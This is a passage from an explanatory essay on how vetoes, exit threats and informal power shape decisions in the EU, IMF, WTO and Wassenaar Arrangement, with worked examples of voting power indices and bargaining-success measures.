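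Buchanan and Tullock think that a person whom a decision could seriously harm would rationally insist on something close to unanimity, even if bargaining is slow and the group often fails to act. They give the example of a town, which may require nearly all the neighbours to consent to a change in what a landowner may build. Their theory therefore supports majority voting on some subjects and vetoes on others, and the EU treaties roughly follow this division. Niblett lists income tax, defence and foreign policy among the matters on which Britain kept control.

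Opt-outs also let a single state keep control over a subject that the others pool. Britain stayed out of the euro, the 2015 relocation scheme and the Schengen zone, whose members have dropped routine passport checks at their shared borders. But a state has to obtain an opt-out before the issue arises, usually while the others still need its signature on a treaty. What a subject covers can also change, as Britain learned when working hours became a matter of health and safety.

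An emergency brake lets a state wait to object until it sees a particular proposal. Since 2009, an EU member that thinks a draft law would damage the foundations of its criminal justice system has been able to refer the draft to the national leaders, who decide by consensus. If they fail to agree, nine or more members can adopt the law among themselves despite the objection, but it does not bind the objecting state.

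Other ways to resist a decision only delay it. In 1994 the EU was about to admit new members, and John Major's government resisted a rise in the number of votes needed to block a decision. It settled for a promise that ministers would keep looking for agreement when the opposition was large but fell short of the new number. In a statement in the John Major Archive, Major named a legal challenge and the Luxembourg compromise as remedies. Britain had already invoked the compromise without success in 1982.

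A state's last protection is that it can leave. Wolf thought, correctly, that leaving would be painful for Britain but that nobody would try to prevent it. Being able to leave limits how much a state can lose by being outvoted, because it will go once membership becomes worse than its outside option. But it may lose a lot before that point. Keohane thought that authority given up to the Community might be "effectively irreversible", and Malcolm feared that each transfer of powers made a full loss of independence more likely. A state that has built its economy around a shared market can still leave, but if it wants to keep selling there, it will probably end up in Norway's position.

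## The case that powerful states prevail under any voting rule

The third view holds that a state gets its way if it can manage without the others, if it controls which proposals reach them, or if they depend on it for money, markets or protection. Norway, for example, may refuse an EU law, and Britain was free to leave the EU, but both needed the EU's market far more than the EU needed theirs. On this view, a large state may prevail without a veto, even over a small state that has one but does not dare to use it.

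In *Controlling Institutions*, a book about the IMF, the WTO and the EU, Stone explains why informal privileges override written rules. A state with good alternatives to membership cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it on an issue it cares about intensely, because the other members know it could leave. They would rather keep it in, so they allow it these privileges.

### How a threat to leave weakens a veto

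In the earlier example, a state that wanted a rule at 30 used its veto to hold it at 40, although twenty others wanted 70. Now suppose that the twenty can leave and found a new body with the rule at 70, which the objector can join only if it accepts that rule. The objector would keep its veto in the old body but would be the only member left. If staying out would be as bad for the objector as a rule 45 points from the one it wants, it will join, because 70 is only 40 points away. The twenty could set the rule as high as 75 before the objector preferred to stay out.

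The threat to leave also works only if the twenty would be better off carrying it out. Each of them loses 30 points while the rule stands at 40, so each would have to lose less than that in a new body without the objector. If the objector is a large market or the only supplier of something they need, they may lose more, and then the veto holds.

The United States and the European Community made a threat of this kind in world trade. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the WTO, normally decided by consensus. Under the treaty's most-favoured-nation rule, each member had to offer every other member the lowest tariff it offered anyone. According to Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, the large economies mostly bargained with each other and cared little about small markets. Developing countries could therefore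 keep their own tariffs high and still benefit from the large economies' cuts.

Market size gave the large economies their bargaining power. The United States produced about 65 per cent of the members' combined output in the early years. By 1973 its share had fallen below 40 per cent and the Community's had passed 20 per cent, so the two began to settle matters together, often with Canada and Japan. These four then presented the result to the other members as a finished deal.

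In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, the Americans and Europeans wanted new rules on services, investment and intellectual property. Many developing countries stayed out of those talks. *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform* (Raghavan 1990), a report from Geneva written from a developing-country viewpoint, noted that some of these countries' diplomats privately expected not to sign the results. The existing treaty seemed to allow this, because most amendments needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members and bound only those who accepted them, and a change to the most-favoured-nation rule needed acceptance by every member.

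In October 1990 the United States and the Community circulated informal papers proposing that countries could accept one agreement only if they accepted nearly all of them. The Community thought it unwise to leave the GATT at that stage, but in its paper it kept withdrawal in reserve as "leverage" in case too few countries accepted.

A year later, Steinberg writes, the two agreed on a plan they at first called "the power play". They would withdraw from the GATT of 1947 and sign a new treaty, the GATT of 1994, which had the same substance but was legally separate. Their promise of low tariffs to other countries would lapse with the old treaty, and they would renew it only for countries that accepted all the WTO's multilateral agreements, including several that most developing countries had previously refused. A country that declined would keep its rights under the old treaty, but that treaty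 would no longer cover the world's two largest markets. The WTO opened on these terms in 1995.

Steinberg had worked as a lawyer for the American trade representative, so he may give the American strategy too much credit. But Raghavan's report shows that the Community had put the threat in writing before the round ended. It is harder to tell how much the threat achieved by itself, because the package also contained things that developing countries wanted, such as an end to quotas on their textiles, and some governments would probably have signed without the threat.

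Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) offers an explanation for why powerful states that can do this still keep a rule under which anyone can object, an arrangement he calls "organized hypocrisy". Trade rounds open with bargaining based on the rules, when a small member can refuse and the result benefits everyone roughly equally. The consensus procedure then gives powerful states information that they use to set the agenda, presumably because members who are free to object reveal what they would accept. Rounds close with bargaining based on power, which is when binding law is made.

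### Informal American power at the IMF

A member's votes at the IMF depend mainly on its quota, which also determines how much it pays in. According to Mountford, who studied the Fund's governance, the United States had close to 17 per cent of the votes in January 2008, while the 24 countries that elected one of the African directors had 1.41 per cent between them. *IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance* (2020), by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group critical of the Fund, gives the American share as 16.52 per cent.

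The United States can veto changes to the International Monetary Fund's quotas and founding articles, but it cannot veto loans, which the Executive Board can approve by a simple majority of the votes cast. Under the written rule, the United States can neither approve nor block a loan alone. If American wishes still shape lending, that is good evidence for the view that powerful states prevail under any voting rule.

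*The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) describes how a powerful state could prevail under any voting rule. IMF staff negotiate a loan with the borrowing government, and the managing director puts it to the Board, which nearly always approves it unanimously. The Board cannot amend the proposal, so anyone who wants to change the terms must do so before it arrives. This is hard for most directors because they do not see the confidential papers that set the staff's negotiating limits. The United States is better placed because it has the IMF's headquarters in its capital, a large diplomatic service and close contact with the staff. Its director routinely interviewed the heads of IMF missions to Latin America before and after they travelled. In the crises in Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea, senior US Treasury officials were involved in the details of the talks.

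Stone tested whether this access made a difference. A programme starts only if a government applies and the Fund agrees, but the records include only programmes that started. He therefore used a model that estimates the two decisions separately, with more than 14,000 monthly observations from between 1990 and 2002. Recipients of American aid were 39 per cent more likely to have their programmes approved. Aid from other rich countries had no detectable effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect a preference for countries that receive aid. But the estimate for American aid only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and voting with the United States at the United Nations made no difference.

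The second test concerned the policy changes the Fund demands in return for its money. Stone sorted the conditions imposed on 96 countries from 1992 to 2002 into nineteen categories, such as limits on public debt or bank reform. In an average month, a borrower had conditions in six of them. Countries that received a lot of American aid had conditions in fewer categories, and for the largest recipients this effect outweighed all the others in the model.

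But it appeared only where the borrower was at least as vulnerable as the average one, with debt payments of at least 18 per cent of exports and at least 10 per cent of debt due within a year. Stone had predicted this. A government uses up goodwill in Washington when it asks for help, so it asks only when it badly needs the money. And the United States helps only countries that matter to it, because lenient loans damage an institution that usually serves US interests.

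Aid is an indirect measure of American intervention. Countries important to Washington may differ from other borrowers in ways the model does not capture, and the Fund's staff may treat them leniently without being asked. But the general finding does not depend on this test alone. Steinwand and Stone (2007), in *The International Monetary Fund*, reviewed the quantitative research and found substantial evidence that major powers influence every stage, from entering a programme to enforcing its conditions.

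Other large shareholders also have some of this influence. Breen argues that the five largest at the time (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain) worked together to reduce the conditions on countries where they stood to lose money. Stone found that France and Britain intervened for some of their former colonies in Africa. But when Japan tried to influence the programmes for Indonesia and South Korea, the United States kept it out, although Japan had one of the largest voting shares.

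In Stone's account, the Fund's written procedures determine what happens whenever the United States does not step in, which is most of the time. The staff apply the ordinary rules to ordinary countries, and the other leading members tolerate American exceptions as long as they remain rare. Stone does not conclude that the Fund is an American tool, and he points out that if it were, it would be hard to explain why weaker states join.

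### Equal vetoes in the European Council

Malta and Germany hold the same veto in the European Council of national leaders. In *Bargaining Power in the European Council*, Tallberg (2007) asked insiders whether the two vetoes were really equal. Because the meetings are closed and leave no official notes, Tallberg relied on 33 interviews, 13 of them with current or former heads of government and foreign ministers and the rest with senior officials.

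Interviewees from large and small states said that size mattered most. One prime minister remarked that Luxembourg could veto something once a decade and Britain once a week. A former secretary general of the Commission said that a veto by Cyprus was not the same as one by Germany. Large states rarely made open threats. Their leaders could speak several times on one subject or introduce a new proposal without warning, which the others would have resented from a small state. When France, Germany and Britain agreed, it was extremely hard to reach a decision far from their position.

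After the EU expanded from 15 to 25 members in 2004, leaders settled more issues before the meetings or in small informal groups at them. The large states dominated those groups, so they kept this influence even though most of the new members were small. Holding out alone also became harder, and one participant said that standing up against 24 others was quite different from blocking five.

Even so, the interviewees said that a veto was very effective on the rare occasions when a leader used it. Small states did best where they cared a great deal and were content with the default outcome, as Luxembourg was on financial services and Greece was on Turkey. Spain did very well in negotiations over the EU's long-term budget by being tough and then accepting a good offer. Most leaders held back to protect their reputation, since a leader who threatens all the time loses credibility. This concern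 restrains only governments that care about their reputation. Hungary under Orbán, with about 2 per cent of the EU's population, blocked far more often than once in a decade.

Interviews show who has a reputation for influence, which may differ from who gets the outcomes they want. Participants may remember the summits where Germany won and forget those where it gave way. Tallberg also concedes that it is hard to separate a state's general size from its strength on the issue at hand, because one would expect the three largest economies to matter most in talks about money anyway.

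Small states also valued chairing the European Council, a formal position unrelated to votes. The chair rotated among all members, and the leader who held it prepared the agenda and heard in private how far each government could compromise. Representatives of small and medium-sized states tended to rank the chair as their most important source of power. Nearly all of them opposed replacing it with a longer-serving president, a change that took effect in 2009, because they expected this to strengthen the European Council and give the large states more influence.

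### Export controls without Russia's consent

A group of states can also get around a veto without leaving the body. The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, has 42 members, including the United States, most of the EU, Japan and Russia, but not China. Members keep common lists of weapons and of civilian technologies with military uses. Changes to the lists need consensus, so any member can block one. But the lists are not binding in themselves. Each government has to put them into its own export law and decides which sales to license.

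After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments complained that it was blocking important additions to the lists. The talks are confidential, so outsiders cannot check each objection, but the members made only fairly minor updates. Russia had an interest in keeping the lists unchanged, because the additions would have covered technology that its armed forces could use. The other members could not expel it, since that would also have needed consensus.

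When Wassenaar's members could not agree on new export controls, some put them into national law instead. Spain did so in 2023, France and Britain early in 2024, and Canada a few months later. Their controls covered quantum computers and some technology for making advanced chips, in closely matching terms. In September 2024 the United States adopted similar controls and waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries that had done the same, which gave other governments a reason to adopt them too. In 2025 the EU added to its common control list items that Wassenaar's members had been unable to adopt.

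Russia's veto still delayed the controls by a year or more and left the other members free to ignore them. A firm in a country that has not copied the list can sell the technology, and no one can object under the Arrangement. The group that went ahead could accept this because it included most of the important suppliers.

The American campaign to restrict China's chip industry shows how much a state's influence can depend on what its firms supply. In October 2022 the United States imposed its own controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. American firms design most of the chips used for AI, but Dutch and Japanese firms make some of the essential machines, so the controls would have had large gaps without those countries' cooperation. The United States spent months persuading the two governments, and both introduced restrictions in 2023. They had a say over American policy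 because the United States needed their help, even though no voting rule gave them one.

### Vetoes that powerful states could not get around

If powerful states always prevailed, they would not need to use formal rights. Yet the United States has used its right to block consensus at the WTO to great effect. Under the old GATT, a government that lost a trade dispute could stop the ruling from taking effect. Since the WTO was founded in 1995, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, opposes it. The losing side can appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven judges, but appointing a judge still requires consensus, so a single member can block an appointment.

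American governments of both parties came to believe that the judges were making up obligations that no one had negotiated. They could not easily change this by agreement. Steinberg had noted in 2009 that developing countries were uniting to block proposals to reduce the judges' independence. So the United States used its own veto to oppose the reappointment of one judge in 2016 and, from 2017, to block every new appointment. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal.

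Some 130 members have since supported a proposal to start filling the vacancies, and the United States has rejected it more than 80 times. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body with no judges, so the ruling never takes effect. India and Indonesia have done this. The American veto has therefore in practice restored the power every losing party had under the GATT to block a ruling. More than fifty members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use a substitute appeal procedure among themselves, but it does not bind the United States.

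A powerful state prevailed here by using a right that every member holds. Under majority voting, the others would have filled the vacancies years ago. The United States might still have ignored rulings it disliked, as large states sometimes do, but it could not have stopped the court from working for everyone else. The case therefore counts against the claim that the voting rule does not matter, although a small state would have had trouble keeping up such a block against 130 others for so long.

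India comes closer to showing what a weaker member can do, although it is hardly small. In December 2013 the WTO's members agreed on a treaty to speed up customs procedures. The following July, India refused to let them adopt it, because it wanted firmer legal protection for the grain that its government buys and stores. Four months later India let the treaty through after reaching a deal with the United States, under which other members would not bring cases against such food stocks until all members agreed on a permanent solution. In 2024 India and South Africa kept an agreement on investment out of the WTO's rules, although more than 120 members supported it.

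Steinberg describes how developing countries learned to block proposals more effectively after 1995. In the Uruguay Round, they had often taken a common position on a single issue, and a large economy could break up the group by offering one member a better deal on something else. They later bundled several issues, so that each member had something to lose by leaving the coalition. This helped them stop American and European proposals, but they still could not make the rich countries accept theirs. Similarly, India quickly won temporary protection for its food stocks, but a permanent solution needed everyone's consent, and ten years later countries had still not agreed on one.

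States have fought for years over voting shares at the IMF. In 2010 the members agreed to double the Fund's quotas and shift more than 6 per cent of them towards fast-growing economies, which would make China the third-largest shareholder. Part of the package needed 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States could block it with a share of less than 17 per cent. The Obama administration supported the package, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, which delayed the reform for five years. The reform left the United States with just over 16 per cent of the votes, safely above the level needed for a veto. The next increase, which governors approved in 2023, was to raise every quota by half, leaving shares unchanged, although China had wanted a larger share.

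These fights suggest that governments think votes are worth having, but they do not prove that votes bring influence over loans. A quota also affects how much a member can borrow, and governments value rank for its own sake. Stone notes that in the 2009 financial crisis, members tripled the Fund's resources mainly through credit lines, which carry no votes. China contributed without an immediate gain in formal influence, perhaps because it expected one later.

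### When power replaces the rule and when it works through it

Powerful states got around a veto most easily where they could act through their own laws. Governments set tariffs and export controls nationally, so willing ones can adopt matching measures without the state that objects. But an appeal court for all WTO members and a share of the IMF's votes exist only inside those bodies, so members that want them have to satisfy the written rule or set up a smaller arrangement.

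The powerful states also have to agree with each other. In 1991 the United States and the European Community could together threaten to close the two largest markets. If only one of them had left the GATT, a country that refused the package could have kept selling to the other. Steinberg thought they could not do this again, partly because both had since guaranteed low tariffs to many other countries in separate trade agreements. Those agreements have turned out to be a weaker obstacle than he expected. In 2025 the United States put new tariffs on goods from Australia and South Korea, although it had trade agreements with both. But the partnership that had concluded the Uruguay Round was gone. The United States acted without the EU and put tariffs on its goods too.

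The United States exercises its power at the IMF within the rules because it benefits from having them. The Fund can lend faster than Washington can, without a vote in Congress, and largely with other countries' money. Those countries keep contributing because the Fund treats most borrowers by its ordinary standards. Stone thought in 2008 that the United States had intervened too often and had damaged the Fund's legitimacy. A powerful state that still needs other states has reason not to override the rules whenever it likes, because those states would eventually no longer want to fund or obey the body.

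## How influence is measured

Stone looked for American influence in the terms of IMF loans, and Tallberg asked people who had attended the European Council which leaders got their way. Each studied a body under a single voting rule, so neither could show how much influence a state loses when the rule changes. To compare rules, researchers either calculate how often a member's vote would change the outcome under each rule, or compare what each government wanted with what it got. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same veto.

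### How often a single vote decides

A voting power index measures how often a member's vote would decide the result, based on the voting rule alone. A member with twice the votes does not necessarily have twice the power. Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, illustrate this with two voters, one with two votes and the other with four. If a decision needs three votes, the larger voter decides everything alone. If it needs five, neither can pass anything without the other, so they are equally powerful.

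To calculate a member's Banzhaf index, take every possible combination of yes and no votes by the other members, and find the share of them in which the member's own vote would settle the result. A body with n members has 2ⁿ⁻¹ such combinations, so:

Banzhaf index = (combinations in which the member's vote decides) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a different index in 1954. Imagine that the members join the yes side one at a time, in random order. At some point one member's arrival brings the side up to the number of votes it needs. The Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all n! possible orders in which a given member is the one who does this. If s other members are already on the yes side and the next arrival decides, there are s!(n − s − 1)! orders in which that happens, so:

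Shapley–Shubik index = sum of s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!, over all the combinations that the member turns from losing to winning

Because exactly one member decides in each order, the members' indices add up to 1.

These calculations can show that a state has a vote but no influence over the outcome. In the Council of the European Economic Community in 1958, a proposal from the Commission needed twelve of the seventeen votes, so Luxembourg's single vote could decide the result only if the other members cast exactly eleven in favour. Each of the others had either four votes or two, so their total was always even and could never be eleven.

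France's vote decided the outcome if the other states had cast between eight and eleven votes in favour. Leaving Luxembourg aside, this could happen in five ways. Germany and Italy could be in favour alone or with one of Belgium and the Netherlands, or Belgium and the Netherlands could both be in favour with either Germany or Italy. Luxembourg could vote either way in each case, so France's vote decided the outcome in ten of the 32 possible combinations of the other states' votes. Belgium's vote did so in six.

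| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 31.3% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 18.8% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

Petróczy and Csató credit the discovery to a 1976 paper by Steven Brams and Paul Affuso. The rule had already changed in 1973, when Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell to 2 of 58, but its vote could now decide the outcome, because the four largest members together had 40 votes and a proposal needed 41. Before 1973, Luxembourg's score of zero applied only to majority votes on Commission proposals, and it had a veto wherever the treaty required unanimity.

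Petróczy and Csató calculated the Shapley–Shubik index for today's Council and then varied the thresholds for states and population. Germany has 18.6 per cent of the population and an index of 17.9 per cent. Malta has 0.12 per cent of the population and an index of 0.83 per cent, because it counts as one state towards the fifteen that a decision needs. At present, 13.2 per cent of possible combinations of members can pass a decision. In 2023 a Franco-German working group proposed requiring 60 per cent of both states and population, which would cut this share to 8.4 per cent because seventeen states would have to agree. Requiring fourteen states and 61 per cent of the population would raise it to 20.8 per cent, and no member's index would fall by more than about 2 per cent of its present value. The EU could therefore make decisions considerably easier to pass with little change in its members'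 relative positions.

Neither index uses any information about what governments want, so both measure only formal influence. The Banzhaf index assumes that each member votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. The Shapley–Shubik index fits a situation in which some proposals appeal to everybody and others to nobody, and Petróczy and Csató prefer it because they think EU governments tend to want similar things. Under both indices, France is as likely to side with Malta as with Germany. A decent argument for ignoring preferences is that a voting rule may last for decades, and today's alliances are a poor guide to those of 2050.

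Voting power indices also leave out everything a government does besides voting, such as the speech that won Persia its concession from the Postal Union. Panke (2008), in *The Influence of Small States in the EU*, describes how small states can make up for having few votes and few officials by concentrating on a few subjects, as Belgium did on monetary union, or by acting as mediators, since hardly anyone thinks them strong enough to impose their own interests.

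### Blocking, initiating and the body's power to act

The Shapley–Shubik index can also fail to show the loss of a veto. In a body of nine equal members, each member's index is one-ninth under both unanimity and simple majority, even though moving from unanimity to simple majority removes every member's veto.

The American sociologist James Coleman offered a way around this. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, separated a member's power to prevent action from its power to initiate action, and both of these from the power of the whole body to act. Let W be the number of combinations of members that can pass a decision, out of 2ⁿ, and let d be the number of those that would fail if one given member left. Then:

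Body's power to act = W ÷ 2ⁿ

Member's power to prevent = d ÷ W

Member's power to initiate = d ÷ (2ⁿ − W)

Nine members can form 512 combinations of yes voters, including the one with none. Under unanimity, only the combination of all nine can pass a decision, and it fails if any member leaves. Under simple majority, 256 combinations have the required five votes or more. A member voting yes is essential if exactly four of the other eight also vote yes, which can happen in 70 ways, so its power to prevent is 70 ÷ 256.

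| Votes needed | Body's power to act | Member's power to prevent | Member's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 6 of 9 | 25.4% | 43.1% | 14.7% |
| 5 of 9 | 50.0% | 27.3% | 27.3% |

Opponents of pooling point to the fall in each member's power to prevent, from 100 to 27 per cent, while supporters point to the rise in its power to initiate. The formulas do not show which matters more. "Initiate" is slightly misleading, because it means only that the member's support would turn a failing proposal into a successful one. A government in the EU Council may have plenty of this power and still be unable to introduce a proposal, since that is normally the Commission's job.

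Coleman found that the rules of the United Nations Security Council had nearly immobilised it from the start and that enlargement made this worse. His method of counting shows how. The original Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. Only 57 of 2,048 combinations met that condition, or 2.8 per cent. Since 1966 it has had fifteen members and needed nine votes, again including all five, and the figure is 2.6 per cent. (Both figures treat an abstention by a permanent member as a veto, which the Council in practice does not.)

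Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, applied Coleman's three measures to the IMF and the EU Council. They suit the IMF well because its largest member, the United States, is much more able to block decisions than to initiate them. On changes to the founding articles, the United States has 100 per cent power to prevent action but little power to initiate it, because it also needs most of the other votes.

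Coleman warned that an analysis of the rules does not by itself predict behaviour, and the nine-member body shows how misleading such an analysis can be. If a yes and a no are equally likely, as the calculation assumes, a member's vote decides the result 0.4 per cent of the time under unanimity and 27 per cent of the time under simple majority. If each member instead favours a proposal with probability 0.9, as in the earlier example from the theory of constitutions, a member's vote is decisive under unanimity whenever the other eight all vote yes, which happens 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). Under simple majority, it is decisive only when the other eight split evenly, which happens about 0.5 per cent of the time. Changing only the assumed probability therefore reverses the ranking of the two rules.

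### Why counts of lost votes mislead

Another way to judge influence is to count how often the other members outvote a state. Staal, an economist at Karlstad University, studied the public voting records with Marco Fantini. The Council held 1,762 votes between February 2004 and December 2012, and in 1,177 of them every government voted yes without conditions.

It is unlikely that 25 or more governments really agreed that often. A chair usually calls a vote only after months of changes to the text, when the proposal is clearly going to pass. By then a government that dislikes the result has little to gain from voting no, and may prefer to keep the goodwill of the others. Bicchi and Arregui (2025), in *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU*, describe public disagreement in the Council as taboo and warn that votes against may greatly understate how often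 governments disagree.

Suppose that, on a numerical scale, one government wants a rule set at 30 and another wants it at 60, and the Council adopts 70. The first votes yes because it has obtained a few extra years to comply, and the second votes no because farmers at home are angry. A count of lost votes would record a win for the first government and a loss for the second, although the rule is 40 points from what the first wanted and only 10 from what the second wanted. For the same reason, Britain's high share of winning votes is weak evidence of how closely EU laws matched what it wanted.

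Counting a state's lost votes is even less useful for comparing voting rules. Under unanimity no state can be outvoted, so the count is zero however much a state concedes to get an agreement. If the veto is removed, the count can only stay at zero or rise.

Staal and Fantini made more promising use of the records by adding governments' actual alignments to the voting weights. They coded each vote as a yes, an abstention or a no, and calculated the correlation between each pair of governments' votes. They used a rank correlation, which needs only the order of the three responses, because a no is not exactly twice as much dissent as an abstention. A government's support is the sum of the members' voting weights, each multiplied by that member's correlation with the government, so an ally with many votes adds more support than an equally close ally with few.

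On this measure, ordinary indices overestimated the influence of the large states, which were in the minority more often, and underestimated that of several smaller ones. The Lisbon Treaty moved voting weight towards the four biggest members. Austria, Greece and Ireland lost voting weight but, by the same measure, no support, because one or more of the big states usually sided with them.

The correlations still depend on the third of votes in which somebody dissented openly, and these may not be typical of private disagreements. A government that always agrees with Germany will score well even if Germany never listens to it.

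### How far the outcome lies from what a state wanted

To measure bargaining success, researchers need to know what each government wanted before the bargaining began. The Council rarely publishes this information, so teams of researchers have gone to Brussels to ask for it.

The largest collection of such interviews is *Decision-Making in the European Union*, or DEU. The researchers choose proposals that caused real disagreement and break each into its disputed issues. For each issue, they ask officials who know the negotiations to describe the most extreme positions, which become 0 and 100 on a scale, and to place each government's preferred outcome and the final decision on it. The officials also rate the issue's salience, or how much it mattered to each government, from 0 to 100. The researchers check the answers against documents and other interviews. Bicchi and Arregui report that the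 third version covers 363 issues in 141 proposals from 1999 to 2019, based on 494 interviews. The latest version, *DEU IV* (Bicchi and Arregui 2026), uses interviews with 119 experts to apply the method to party groups in the European Parliament.

The simplest measure of a government's loss is the distance between the position it wanted and the outcome. Golub, in *How the European Union does not work*, objects that this treats a trivial disappointment like a serious one, and multiplies the distance by salience:

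Salience-weighted loss = |position − outcome| × salience

Golub illustrates the difference with an EU law on honey. The issue was whether jars had to show where the honey came from. On the scale, 0 meant no compulsory label and 100 meant a label naming the region. The outcome, placed at 80, required honey from outside the EU to carry its country of origin, made special provisions for blended honeys, and allowed producers to name the region under certain conditions.

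| Member | Position | Salience | Distance from outcome | Salience-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Belgium | 70 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Luxembourg | 55 | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| Ireland | 40 | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Denmark, Finland, Germany, Sweden (each) | 20 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| France, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain (each) | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Netherlands, United Kingdom (each) | 0 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 |

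Portugal did three times as well as Germany by distance alone, but worse once distance was weighted by how much each country cared about it, because Portugal cared four times as much as Germany.

The weighting is a strange way to measure influence, though it makes sense as a measure of disappointment. If Portugal had cared as little about honey as Germany did, the same outcome would have given it a loss of 400 instead of 1,600. Governments that care about few things will therefore look successful whatever they do, so Golub later controls for how often each state took a position. It is also hard to know whether a rating of 80 means the same for one government as for another. The experts rated each issue separately, and Golub regrets that nobody asked them to rank all 162 issues in the first version of the data against each other.

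Seemingly minor choices about the data also change the results. Sometimes a government took no position, usually because it did not care much. Some researchers drop these cases, while others estimate the missing positions. Golub compared each of the four largest states with each of the eleven smaller ones, and found that seven of the 44 pairs differed significantly when he left the missing positions blank and fourteen when he filled them in. He also criticises earlier studies for comparing only each state's average and the uncertainty around it. If one state does slightly better than another on nearly every issue, their averages can look much the same, and only an issue-by-issue comparison shows the difference.

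The method also depends on governments telling the truth about what they want, or at least on officials recognising when they don't. A government that would be happy with 40 might ask for 0 so it can appear to compromise. If the outcome is 50, its measured loss is 50 but its real loss is 10. A government that expects to lose might ask for something close to the likely result and appear to succeed. Golub thinks the positions are good enough to use, because the interviewers asked several people about each case and other researchers have checked the answers against outside sources. Bicchi and Arregui agree that these checks help, but point out that interviewers and interviewees both have biases and that nobody can calculate a margin of error for them.

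The interviews also don't cover disputes that never became proposals. Bicchi and Arregui warn that powerful interests can keep an issue from reaching the Council. That would be an effective use of power, but the data would not show it.

A last difficulty is that a state's distance from the outcome does not show whether the decision helped it. Suppose two states both end up 40 points from what they wanted, but if nothing had passed, one would have been 60 points away and the other 5. The decision helped the first and hurt the second, yet they have the same score. Golub follows most earlier researchers in ignoring this default outcome, on the grounds that models which rely on it predict EU decisions less well. That may be fine for ranking governments by how satisfied they are, but it is a problem for studying vetoes, because a veto lets a state keep the default.

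### Scores for whole organisations

Hooghe and Marks's scores for pooling and delegation allow comparisons between organisations as different as the IMF and the Andean Community, which neither voting records nor interviews in Brussels can provide. But each score describes the authority of a whole organisation, so it doesn't distinguish between members. The IMF's pooling score is the same for the United States and Chad, although the United States has far more votes.

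A rise in the pooling score does not show which members gained or lost influence. The scores also miss changes in practice, such as the Luxembourg compromise, because they describe formal rules.

The scores are still useful if they can be combined with comparable data on bargaining success from many organisations. Researchers could then test whether small or isolated members do worse where states pool more. But as far as Bicchi and Arregui know, nothing like the Brussels interviews exists for other international bodies.

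### Influence and luck

Austria got exactly what it wanted on honey labels and had the best score of all fifteen governments, but this is weak evidence that it was the most influential. Austria cared little about the issue. The governments that cared most wanted an even stricter rule, and their pressure probably moved the outcome to the position Austria already held.

Suppose the outcome were the average of all the positions, weighted by salience. That average is 72.5, much closer to the actual outcome of 80 than the unweighted average of 55. It would be 72.3 without Austria and 68.8 without Spain. On this crude model, Austria moved the result by 0.2 points and Spain moved it by 3.7, although Spain ended with a loss. The real bargaining was more complicated, but no measure based only on distance could distinguish a state's influence on the result from its closeness to it.

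The British political philosopher Brian Barry used "luck" to mean getting what you want without having brought it about. *power and luck* (2012), an essay on the website of the social theorist Steven Lukes, discusses this idea and one by the political scientist Keith Dowding, who defines a person's power as the probability of getting what they want if they act, in all possible worlds that are like the actual one except in what other people want. For Austria, the question would be whether the outcome would still have been 80 if Spain and Italy had wanted no label. Luck in Barry's sense may last a long time, but it depends on other people. The essay gives the example of the Taliban, whose interests fitted well enough with those of the United States for a while and then no longer did.

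Luxembourg had a voting power index of zero in 1958, but it could still have had perfect bargaining success by luck if it had always wanted the same outcome as a winning majority.

The distinction between getting a result and bringing it about explains why measures of the veto can disagree sharply. In the nine-member body where each member favours a proposal with probability 0.9, a state gets the result it wants about 90 per cent of the time under simple majority and 49 per cent under unanimity, but its own vote decides the result far more often under unanimity.

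Many governments would happily accept that, and it would be somewhat odd to say they had lost. Decisive votes under unanimity also show less influence than the term suggests, because most are yes votes by a state that chose not to block. A state stops a proposal alone in only about 4 per cent of cases under unanimity. But a state that gets its way because others agree with it has no protection when they stop agreeing. The veto's defenders worry mostly about that possibility, and a record of good results does not address their concern.

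### What a test of the veto question would need

Influence is hard to test mainly because each negotiation happens only once. If ministers adopt a law by majority, researchers cannot observe how the same ministers would have negotiated it under unanimity. They might have left the default in place, adopted something weaker, or paid the objector to give way. Researchers have to use comparisons to estimate the outcome they cannot observe.

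The best comparison would follow the same governments on subjects that moved from unanimity to majority voting and on similar subjects that did not. Suppose a state's average distance from the outcome falls from 35 to 30 points on the subjects that changed, but from 35 to 25 on those that kept the veto. Losing the veto would then appear to have left the state 5 points further from the outcome, even though its results improved. That conclusion would hold only if the two groups of subjects would otherwise have developed in the same way. They may well not have, because governments tend to keep the veto where they most fear losing. For the same reason, even a careful study of the subjects where they gave it up would be a poor guide to the effect of majority voting on foreign policy or income tax.

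Such a study would have to include the proposals that failed. In the earlier example, one state's veto held a rule at 40, and the twenty others each lost 30 points. A collection of adopted laws would omit this case, so unanimity would look better than it was. The researchers would also need to know the default for each issue and, ideally, which proposals the Commission never made because it expected a veto.

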